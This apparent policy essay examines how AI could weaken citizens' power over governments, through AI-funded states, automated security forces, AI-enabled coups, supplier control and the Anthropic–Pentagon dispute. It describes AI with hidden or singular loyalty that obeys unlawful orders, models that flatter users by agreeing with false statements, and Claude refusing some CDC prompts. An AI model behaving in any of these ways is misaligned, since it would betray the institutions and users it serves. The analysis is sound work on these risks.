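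Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few systems, so a flaw in one could appear in all its copies. If 500 copies of a model receive the same unlawful order in the same circumstances, they may all comply or all refuse, so another 500 would add little protection. This could also benefit the public, because a model that dependably refused unlawful orders would leave a ruler with no one to carry them out, which no human army can guarantee.

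If an AI system refused an order, the ruler could reword it and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting the system to comply, the ruler would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A human officer would remember the earlier attempts and might report them, but an AI system would do so only if its developers had given it a memory and somebody to report to. Much also depends on whether they trained it to put the law or one leader first.

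### Where rights came from

Tilly gives the classic support for the claim that rulers' needs helped to secure rights. When ordinary Europeans vigorously resisted the demands of war and state-building, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Resistance worked much better when part of the ruling class joined in. The rebellions of Tudor England changed political institutions far less than the revolution of 1640, in which many of the gentry turned against Charles I.

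Tilly contrasts European states with the many states that gained independence in the twentieth century and got their weapons and military expertise from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union. Rulers of these newer states did not have to bargain with the population to build an army, and their armies came to overshadow every other institution. A government that bought an AI-run security force would be in a similar position. Still, former colonies differed from old European states in many other ways, so the source of their weapons cannot fully explain why their armies became so dominant. Tilly also describes the European pattern as true only "very, very generally".

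Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that the English parliament arose because the crown was already strong, which reverses the usual account of how parliaments began. Thirteenth-century kings ordered nobles to attend, and since the eleventh century failure to appear at the king's court had been treated as a sign of rebellion. Towns and counties had to send representatives, at their own expense, with full power to bind them to whatever the meeting decided. In countries such as France, where social groups were strong enough to bargain hard with the king, representation never became the basis of government across the whole country.

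Countries with strong parliaments generally collected more tax per head than other countries. Boucoyannis also rejects the most famous example of a bargain over taxation, the American colonies, because Britain's demand for taxes and the colonists' demand for representation led to a revolution rather than a bargain.

This is a serious objection to the idea that weak rulers granted rights in exchange for money, but it does not refute the whole argument. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may have been important later, when existing parliaments survived, grew and admitted more of the population. Taxation also has a role in this account, because nobles who had to pay taxes had a reason to attend the institution that set them, and eventually to use it to limit the king. Where the crown did not tax the nobility, representative institutions declined.

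The important question about AI is whether established institutions would survive if the state stopped needing most of its citizens, and we can't answer it from the history of medieval England. But Boucoyannis's account suggests that if a government taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers, those companies would have the strongest reason to care about parliament, and would want it to serve their interests.

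### Oil states as a test

A rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, is the closest existing thing to a state that does not need its taxpayers. The formula above shows why this might matter. Free speech and freedom of assembly make people more productive, which increases tax revenue, but they also help people organise a rebellion. A ruler with a large R loses much less money by suppressing these freedoms than a ruler who lives on taxes.

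Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on governments facing revolutionary pressure. Those with oil income or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and became more likely to turn authoritarian, while those without such income tended to provide more public goods and to democratise.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries over recent decades and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Such comparisons can mislead, because countries with oil may have been autocratic for other reasons. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Ross and a co-author later replied that the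 harm appeared only after the 1970s, once governments had taken control of oil revenue from foreign companies.

These findings may be compatible. If oil matters mainly when a ruler faces a revolt, its effect could be hard to see in an average that includes many years without one. Oil also seems less dangerous to a country that already has strong institutions. Norway was a democracy when it began producing oil in the 1970s, and it still is. The evidence suggests that income that does not depend on citizens can help a threatened ruler resist democracy, but does not by itself destroy a working democracy.

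It is also unclear how much AI revenue would resemble oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare them because a state funded by taxes on AI profits, like an oil state, would have less reason to invest in its people or listen to them. But AI companies need customers. Household spending is about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners while its own population stays poor, but AI companies that put their customers out of work might lose much of their income, at least until they could sell mainly to governments and one another.

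Unlike oil fields, AI companies can also move, or threaten to. Boucoyannis describes a common view in political economy that owners of mobile wealth can bargain harder because they can leave. A government that relied on a few AI companies might therefore depend less on its citizens but more on the companies.

The most important difference between oil and AI is that AI might replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, which makes it more worrying. Oil money replaces only taxpayers, and rulers of oil states still have to spend some of it on keeping human soldiers and officials loyal. If AI does replace them, even firm evidence that oil is harmless to democracy would not show that AI is harmless too.

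### What AI would have to replace

A ruler would gain little by replacing only one of these groups. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders had the army's support but eventually returned power to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was widespread across society. A ruler with robot soldiers would face the same problem if the country still needed human doctors, engineers and farmers who were unwilling to cooperate. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace these people too. That AI would have to be able to do most physical and mental work, which is much harder than automating a benefits office.

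The restraint could weaken well before that point, since each group a ruler stops needing loses some bargaining power. The last step of the argument also assumes that nothing replaces the lost restraint, but elections, courts and constitutional limits might still bind rulers who no longer needed anyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that, and argue that citizens could gradually lose influence even while they continued to vote.

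### Human staff have also served tyrants

Human cooperation made many of history's worst crimes possible. Most of Leopold's soldiers in the Congo obeyed orders to terrorise the population. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials applied a ruinous rule to families who had made small mistakes. People who serve the state have also used their power against elected governments. In 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and began a dictatorship that lasted almost 17 years. If people so often obey terrible orders and sometimes disobey legitimate ones, the restraint that could be lost if AI replaces them may not be worth much.

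The reply is that even partial restraint limits what rulers can do. Kulveit and colleagues concede that societies run by people have stripped people of their rights and even produced genocide, but point out that these systems still relied on people. They say this reliance left people some influence and meant that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Davidson adds that leaders who want to seize power currently have to offer their supporters a plausible ideology and justification, which makes an open power grab harder. We also see only the orders that rulers gave. Some leaders must have wanted to do worse and held back because they expected their staff to refuse, though nobody can say how often this happened.

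This reply is more convincing for some countries than for others. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order or overthrow an elected government because they can act on their own judgement, so replacing them would remove both abilities. In the United States, where Davidson considers military personnel strongly opposed to breaking the law, that would mostly remove a safeguard. In a country whose army regularly overthrows elected governments, an automated force that obeyed the constitution might be an improvement, if the people controlling it could not change its instructions.

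## How citizens could lose influence without anyone seizing power

A state could stop serving its citizens even if nobody cancelled an election, broke a law or planned to take power. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and think it could affect the economy and culture as well as the state. For this to happen, AI only has to become cheaper or better than people at one job after another, and doesn't have to seek power itself.

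The argument consists of six claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| States and economies serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will | Observation, with large differences between countries |
| They do so partly because people vote and make choices, and partly because they need people's work and cooperation | Observation for voting; inference from history for the rest |
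| If they need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken | Inference from cases such as oil states, where findings conflict |
| Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI will help them do it more effectively | Observation in a few cases, such as Robodebt; conjecture for more capable AI |
| Losses in one area cause losses in others, for instance when rich companies shape the law | Observation today; conjecture about how much AI would add |
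| People could eventually lose almost all influence, and even the means to survive | Conjecture |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to make the last claim more precise. It rates people's effective influence from 0 to 1, but counts a low rating as permanent disempowerment only if every realistic way of restoring influence is also permanently lost. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to that outcome. The rating also doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people, so a country where a dozen people decide everything could still score well.

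### Taxes, security forces and law

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways a state could come to need its citizens less. One is through taxation. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, as a rentier state does.

How much influence citizens lose depends on what happens to wages. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model of how automation affects wages, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, if automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and AI reaches it, wages collapse. The model does not predict whether the conditions for a collapse will hold.

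*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use and urges legislatures to act before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Such a tax could pay for pensions and hospitals, but it would not restore citizens' bargaining power, because the money would still come from AI.

Automating the security forces could also weaken citizens' influence. Governments with automated police and armies would not need soldiers' consent, and AI surveillance could make protests easier to contain. Historical evidence that citizens gained influence because leaders needed soldiers is better than the evidence that they gained it because leaders feared revolt. The literature review in *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reports that most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, when leaders were asking ordinary people to fight. However,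 how heavily armed a population is has little correlation with how democratic its government is.

However, rights can outlast the need that produced them. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Germany suspended it in 2011, and neither country took away anyone's vote as a result. Both still needed volunteers, workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only that citizens can keep their rights after losing one kind of bargaining power.

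Finally, citizens could lose influence through the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to consult AI about which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Most people today rely on lawyers to explain statutes, but a citizen's lawyer does not work for the government and can argue against its reading of a law in front of a judge. If one government AI system drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the judges, a citizen would have nobody independent to ask.

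### What pushes governments towards AI

Governments could refuse to replace human institutions with AI, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition with other states, the cost and speed of administration, and leaders' wish for control make refusal difficult.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition could defeat an international agreement. Most countries agree to slow automation, but one cheats, and its automated industries take over world markets. In a related scenario from Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), governments that fear their rivals and badly need growth exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation. Both scenarios illustrate the competitive pressure on governments, but neither shows how strong it would be.

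Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each gain 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. But if the contest may continue, a state that rushes gains 5 once and then 1 a year, because its rival then rushes too. If both keep holding back, each gains 3 every year. A state does at least as well by holding back if the chance of another year is always at least 50%.

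In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that cooperation between states should be feasible because only a few of them lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. This argument fails if a one-year lead could settle the contest permanently, since the loser could never retaliate. It also fails if states cannot tell whether a rival is cheating.

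Competition is also much stronger in some parts of government than in others. A state has a strong reason to automate air defence if a rival's AI can direct missiles faster than human officers can respond, but a rival's automated benefits office puts little pressure on it to automate its own. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that countries will adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. The European Union, for example, has strong employment protection, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI and public debate about it. These differences make a single worldwide outcome less likely, but slow countries could still follow if the fast ones did visibly better.

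Governments already face pressure to cut costs and work faster. The Dutch government, for example, announced its savings before it had a plan for the AI that is supposed to help deliver them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that when AI can allocate resources at machine speed, institutions will come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. A series of reasonable budget decisions is enough to bring this about, without any malice. The savings appear in the next budget, while the cost of a bad decision may not appear until years later, in someone else's budget.

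Governments face pressure to rely on AI, but so far it has not overwhelmed them. They keep many slow and expensive procedures on purpose, including jury trials, public hearings and second chambers of parliament, and people accept the results partly because others had time to object. Most governments have also been slow to adopt AI, and AI-written claims and letters are giving their officials more work.

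Leaders who want control might prefer obedient software to officials who argue. But they also have a reason to avoid advice that nobody can check and suppliers that nobody can replace. The Tang emperors who bypassed a slow civil service, for example, ended up depending on the eunuchs who carried their orders. The wish for control could therefore explain why citizens would lose influence to their leaders, but not why leaders would give up their own.

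### Would AI-reliant governments perform better?

Competition forces a state to copy its rivals only if their AI-reliant governments work better, or if its leaders believe they do. Jedlička compares reactions to AI with a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. A government that fears falling behind may similarly automate whether or not automation works.

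AI's advantages are clearest in routine work. It can process claims at any hour and apply the same rule to every applicant, for much less than a clerk's wages. But it can also repeat the same mistake every time. Suppose clerks decide 100,000 benefit claims a year and get 5% wrong. Their 5,000 mistakes fall on all sorts of people, and someone who applies again will probably get the right answer. An AI system that gets 1% wrong makes only 1,000 mistakes, but if they all come from one misapplied rule about seasonal work, the same 1,000 people could get the wrong answer every year.

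A single faulty rule is also easier to fix than the habits of a thousand clerks, so AI could still do much better than human institutions if someone can force a correction. In the Robodebt case, lawyers and a tribunal member identified the faulty rule years before the government stopped using it. Such delays could become more common if, as Niu suspects, smoothly run organisations hide their failures.

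A government may also lose the people who could notice a mistake. Carvalho argues that people competing with AI will put less effort into learning skills and will have fewer successful people to learn from. Human ability would then decline, rather than stay fixed while AI overtakes it. In the extreme case, Carvalho thinks the economy could shrink. This is conjecture about an unlikely outcome, but a milder version could occur in a tax office. Senior auditors learn their work by doing simple audits, so an office that automates these may have nobody qualified to promote in 15 years.

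Autocrats also have the problem that people are afraid to tell them the truth. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that AI could make this worse. If citizens hide their opinions and officials falsify their reports, AI trained on that data will repeat the distortions, and the ruler may trust them more because they come from a machine.

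Niu illustrates the problem with a story about the Qin dynasty, which ruled China in the third century BC. The chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials present, some of whom agreed with Zhao. Zhao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. AI models can also agree with false statements, even without threats. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can teach the models to agree with people instead of correcting them. Niu cites 2023 research that found language models systematically agreed with users' stated views, even wrong ones.

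Von Knebel expects the opposite effect, because AI could remove one of autocrats' traditional weaknesses by helping them process information. Each effect is plausible for different kinds of information. Satellite images and electricity use are hard to fake, and AI could help a ruler use them to check whether a factory is really working. They would be much less useful for judging whether the factory's workers were close to revolt.

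Speed may matter less than the ability to cope with failures. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Adding AI agents to such systems makes them more complex and leaves people less time to react.

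Suppose one country automates its government immediately. Each year it gains $10 billion but loses $6 billion to failures. Another country spends five years training staff and building backup systems, then gains the same $10 billion a year but loses only $3 billion. After about 12 years, the slower country's total net benefit overtakes the faster one's. The argument depends on how much an early lead speeds up later growth, because the slower country would never catch up if the early gains let the first country grow much faster. Jackson's own case also rests on hypothetical futures rather than measured losses.

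No AI-reliant state exists yet, so the closest evidence on how one would perform comes from comparing democracies with autocracies. Von Knebel cites a 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that GDP per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. Researchers disagree about why. If part of the reason is that democratic governments have to listen to people and invest in them, a government that used AI to avoid doing so might process forms faster but still make its country poorer.

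### An imagined democracy

Suppose a democracy starts using AI for its economic forecasts. The finance ministry employs 300 economists, who check the forecasts against their own. After five years the AI forecasts are clearly more accurate, so the ministry stops replacing economists who retire.

By year 10, only 20 staff are left. They can see whether a forecast contradicts itself, but they can no longer produce one on their own. Ministers sign budgets that the AI system has drafted. The opposition uses the same system because no other system has access to the government's data. Nobody has broken a rule, and the budgets are better than they used to be.

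By year 15, taxes on wages have fallen from 60% of government revenue to 20%, and most of the rest comes from AI companies. Every citizen receives a monthly payment, and most people are richer than before. A party wins an election after promising to close a data centre that uses too much of one region's water. The AI system then forecasts that closing it would cut the monthly payment by a third. The forecast may be right, but nobody in parliament can check it, and the new government drops its promise.

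In relative disempowerment, people lose influence while their living standards hold. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a future like this for the United States in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. In her scenario, elections continue, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help parties choose their candidates. The candidates compete over who will give voters the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment.

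It is hard to say exactly when the citizens of the imagined country lost their influence, since governments have always relied on experts. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that people can be influenced and still keep their agency, depending on whether the influence comes from authorities they recognise and whether they have a meaningful way to resist it. In year 5 the citizens had a meaningful way to resist, because parliament could ask 300 economists for a second opinion. By year 15 they could still vote against the government, but no government they elected could check the advice it received.

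In year 25 electricity becomes scarce. Data centres can outbid households for it, and the monthly payment no longer covers food and heating. The government does not need these people's taxes, and automated police contain their protests. This is absolute disempowerment, because people can no longer secure their basic needs and freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues liken people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm.

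The early part of this story is close to what governments already do, since some officials approve AI recommendations without checking them. The middle part extrapolates from that and from the history of states that did not depend on their citizens' taxes. The last part is conjecture and much harder to believe, because hungry voters would have an obvious reason to support any party that promised to ration electricity for data centres, and to ignore forecasts that rationing was impossible.

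### Would voters let it happen?

Many people think voters would step in well before that. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a company-like legal form for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Hadshar agrees that Americans are unlikely to lose the vote, but doubts that voting would still decide the most important questions.

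Kulveit pointed to the British monarchy in *Also very rough response*, a discussion with Davidson. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much is collected or how it is spent. Formal power can therefore survive long after real power has gone. Another participant objected that the monarchy did not lose its power peacefully. Charles I was executed, parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to their predecessors.

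The objection is right about the history, but the example is still relevant to citizens. Kings lost these struggles because they needed money and soldiers that other people controlled. Citizens could lose influence for the opposite reason, if the people in government no longer needed anything from them. A parliament in that position would not have to defeat its voters in a civil war to be able to ignore them.

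Democracies also fail without AI. Von Knebel cites data showing 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study which found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline has begun. The right to vote is therefore not enough to preserve democracy. These countries also still needed their workers and taxpayers, which suggests that economic bargaining power is not enough either. Its loss therefore looks somewhat less decisive than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

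Jedlička's main criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In Jedlička's view, they treat people as onlookers and include only feedback that makes things worse. New technology has often provoked organised opposition, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023, demanding rules on AI. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious conflict, which could slow it down, divert it or reverse it.

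Resistance is likely, but it may not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The writers won limits on AI in their contract because studios could not make new scripts without them. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual power by bringing many of them together in workplaces where a strike did real damage. If so, resistance would work best while employers and governments still need people's work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* imagines that people miss this chance because automation makes their lives better at first, and that resistance later seems pointless.

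AI could also help people watch their government. Hadshar wants legislators, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's, and the public to have AI tools for checking facts. In the imagined democracy, a second forecasting system with access to the same data would have let parliament test the claim about the monthly payment. The second system would help less if it came from the same company as the first or learned from the same flawed data.

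Tools that help citizens can also mislead them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI to help large numbers of people discuss politics, but cites a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences on contested issues. It also warns that people who rely on AI to think for them may become worse at thinking. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman imagines an AI system that drafts a ballot initiative for mass deportations and organises signature collection within days, where activists once needed years. The citizens who signed would be exercising a democratic right, but it would be hard to say whose idea the initiative was.

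### Obedient AI and the people it obeys

Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power if AI did what people wanted. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and there are few enough of these leaders that they could agree on a response. Ordinary citizens might well lose influence, but a small group would then have gained it, which is power concentration. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

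Kulveit replied that it depends on whom the AI obeys. If the US government's AI served the state in general, its officials might end up approving whatever the system produced. If it served particular people, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects that both the state and its citizens would fight that. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals. The best answer may be that they would not want to change a system that was working well. This dispute matters less to citizens than it seems, because they could lose their influence in either case.

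They also disagree about money. Davidson points out that people would still own companies and land even if nobody earned wages, and that governments could tax any AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Kulveit answers that property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. Another participant added that people who can work have that to fall back on if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. A population that lived on dividends and state payments would be in the pensioner's position, so it would need a trustworthy government more than workers do.

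Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI could do better, it might be a grave mistake to keep them in charge. But people would need a way to check whether the AI was doing better, and to take decisions back if it was not.

Finally, Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. This is a good reason not to ban AI from government now, but a weaker reason to delay protecting the ability to reverse course. In the imagined democracy, parliament could have kept its 300 economists in year 5 by paying their salaries. By year 15, it would have to train new ones almost from scratch while relying on the AI system to write the budget.

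## Who commands the AI that a state depends on

Whose instructions the government's AI follows determines whether citizens lose their influence to a small group or to nobody in particular. The AI could obey the head of government, the company that supplies it, or the law. It could also be under nobody's control in practice, whatever the rules say.

Suppose AI runs a country's welfare ministry. Two months before an election, the prime minister orders that 40 districts that supported the opposition last time receive no payments until after the vote. The law forbids treating claimants differently because of their politics.

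If the AI obeys the prime minister, the payments stop that night. A ministry staffed by people would need regional managers, programmers and payment clerks to take part, and any of them could warn a newspaper. With the AI, only the prime minister and a few aides need to know. Claimants would notice that their money was missing, but they might not work out the pattern before the election.

If the AI obeys its supplier, the outcome depends on the company's rules and interests. A company that forbids political discrimination may have trained the AI to refuse orders to discriminate, while one that hopes for a bigger contract may not have. The company could also block lawful orders, such as one to prepare a new tax on AI companies, and voters cannot remove its directors.

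An AI that puts the law first will refuse the order, and perhaps report it to a court, but only if it recognises that the order is unlawful. The prime minister could call it a fraud investigation, pick the districts by some measure that matches support for the opposition, and attach a favourable opinion from the government's lawyers. The AI will then comply unless it is willing to reject such opinions, and rejecting them means deciding legal questions that normally belong to judges.

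If nobody is in command, the result depends partly on luck. Different governments and contractors might have added AI systems to the ministry over the years, leaving it with dozens that have conflicting instructions. One might stop the payments, another restart them, and a third list the claimants as suspected fraudsters. Some people would get their money, but nobody could explain why, and a court would struggle to find anyone responsible.

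In most states, several parties will probably share command of the AI. A prime minister may give daily orders to a system that a company has trained, and judges may rule on the results months later. The most important question is who prevails when they disagree, and a government may not learn the answer until a dispute arises.

### How a few people could take over a state

In a Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examine AI that would let a small group succeed every time. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. Anyone planning a coup there would have to win over people who don't want one. The report argues that AI could remove the need for their support in three ways.

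Singular loyalty means an AI workforce puts obedience to one leader or a small group ahead of the law and public office. Hidden loyalty means AI appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. Exclusive access means only a few people can use the strongest AI, which might be far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These conditions can reinforce one another. For example, a president with sole access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to get the army to buy machines that obey the president.

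The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields. Some of the scenarios also depend on robots that can replace soldiers, which no army has yet.

Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, because people will demand that AI in government and the armed forces follow the law. But even leaders who are not considering a coup have reasons to want obedient AI, and they already have the authority to give orders. It is also hard to specify what AI should do when a court and a president disagree about the law, or when it knows too little to judge whether an order is legal.

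In the report's military scenario, a country in a worsening conflict with a rival buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief's orders, which sounds reasonable. Officials are in a hurry, so they have the robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations, which makes a coup possible even though nobody set out to do so.

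The legislature could have prevented this by refusing to pay for the robots, military lawyers by demanding a clear rule, and the supplier by declining to deliver without one. But each would have had to delay a weapon during a crisis because of a danger that seemed theoretical. This makes the scenario fairly believable politically, even though the technology does not exist. The robots would not have to make up the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

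The government scenario happens more openly. A popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch and put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. The resignations might help the president, because the officials most likely to refuse an unlawful order would be among the first to leave.

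A president who commands the government's AI could weaken limits on presidential power without using soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI could examine every tax return, building permit and campaign donation of the president's opponents, and each resulting prosecution might be lawful on its own. Forethought is especially worried about AI loyal to the president replacing staff in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

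In a longer version of this story, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under one government agency and also gains sole use of its strongest systems. The governing party wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns, and the head of state spies on citizens and takes selected opponents to court. The head of state then uses a staged cyberattack, blamed on a foreign power, to justify emergency rule. By the time the head of state dissolves the legislature, nobody can resist effectively.

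This version needs many things to go wrong in turn: the agency's staff keep quiet, voters prove very easy to persuade, and judges accept the emergency. If any of these didn't happen, the head of state might face an angry legislature with plenty of evidence.

Another scenario needs no robots. Most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few senior officers who want to overthrow the government gain control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the army already supports the coup. Soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win, so the false report could become true. This might work with much less advanced AI than the other scenarios require, although officers could still check such surprising news with people they know.

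Exclusive access is harder to predict. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall because training costs are rising, AI may speed up its own development, which would extend the leader's advantage, and governments may merge projects for security. Within each company, fewer people might get to use the strongest systems as these become more dangerous and replace human researchers. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known benchmark of difficult science questions. The same three companies make the strongest public models in late 2026, so the number of leaders has not fallen. However, they also have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much stronger these are.

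### Changing a government overnight

A leader could gain a great deal of power from AI without planning a coup. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes the civil service as ballast that slows changes in government. A new president's orders often have no real effect until thousands of officials change what they do, and those officials usually outlast presidents. If AI did their work, a president could change the behaviour of the whole government at once.

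A single new instruction could redirect welfare spending towards one group, determine whom the immigration authorities investigate, or make a regulator ignore a particular company. Congress would lose influence too, because the discretion that its laws leave to many officials would pass to whoever wrote the instructions.

Schneier and Sanders are probably right that rewriting an AI's instructions would be quick, but one instruction could reach the whole government only if one office controlled all of its AI. The Biden administration alone disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development across federal agencies. Swapping one AI for another would be much simpler than replacing tens of thousands of officials, as they also say, but it could take months. In 2026 the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove a single company's models.

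The time officials take to carry out an unlawful order gives courts a chance to stop it. Suppose a president unlawfully orders the government to cancel benefits for a million people, and a court needs 60 days to block the order. If officials need 300 days to process every case, they will have cancelled benefits for 200,000 people by the time the court rules. An AI system could cancel all million on the first day. The court could order the government to pay the money back, but by then some people would have lost their homes.

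The same delay slows good policies. If voters elected a government that had promised higher disability benefits, the last claimants would wait 300 days for officials to process the increase. Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could help new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly. Elected leaders are also entitled to have their lawful orders obeyed, and officials who obstruct a policy because they dislike it are overriding the voters.

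Quick obedience can therefore be compatible with democracy. It seems legitimate when the law allows the leader to give the order, the public can see it, and a court or a later government can reverse it before it does lasting harm. A 5% rise in benefits meets these conditions, but a secret instruction to audit the government's critics does not, even if each audit would be legal. An order to demolish illegally built houses is harder to judge. The law may permit it and voters may have asked for it, but a court cannot give people back a demolished house, so there is a good argument for having someone check each address first.

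Leaders have the weakest claim to quick obedience when an order affects voters' ability to remove them, such as an order to strike names from the electoral roll or close a newspaper. A new government can reverse ordinary policies after the next election, but these orders could prevent a fair election.

Schneier and Sanders add that AI would raise the stakes of every transfer of power. If the winner of an election controlled the entire government from the first day, the losers would have more to fear, and an incumbent would have a stronger reason to refuse to leave.

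### What a supplier can do

A leader who can rewrite the government's instructions to an AI may still depend on the company that makes it. The company could withdraw the AI, alter it or restrict how the state uses it.

The damage from a withdrawal depends on where the AI runs. A state that uses AI on the company's computers could lose it within minutes. If the state has a copy on its own computers, the company may be unable to switch it off but can refuse to provide the next version. Alterations are harder to notice than a withdrawal, and Schneier and Sanders warn that companies can change the biases of their models in ways that outsiders cannot see.

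A supplier can restrict a state's use of AI through the contract or through the model's behaviour. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nothing suggested that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. But a supplier could deliberately cause such refusals to obstruct an agency.

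### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that led the Pentagon to phase out Claude began in late 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

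On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the military, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

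Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. On 2 March the health department was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and to look for alternatives. So it was the president, not the supplier, who decided to withdraw AI from these agencies suddenly. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts came to different conclusions.

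| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Legal test | Might an adversary sabotage or subvert the system? | Might anyone manipulate the product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions? |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
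| Result | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld the other designation |

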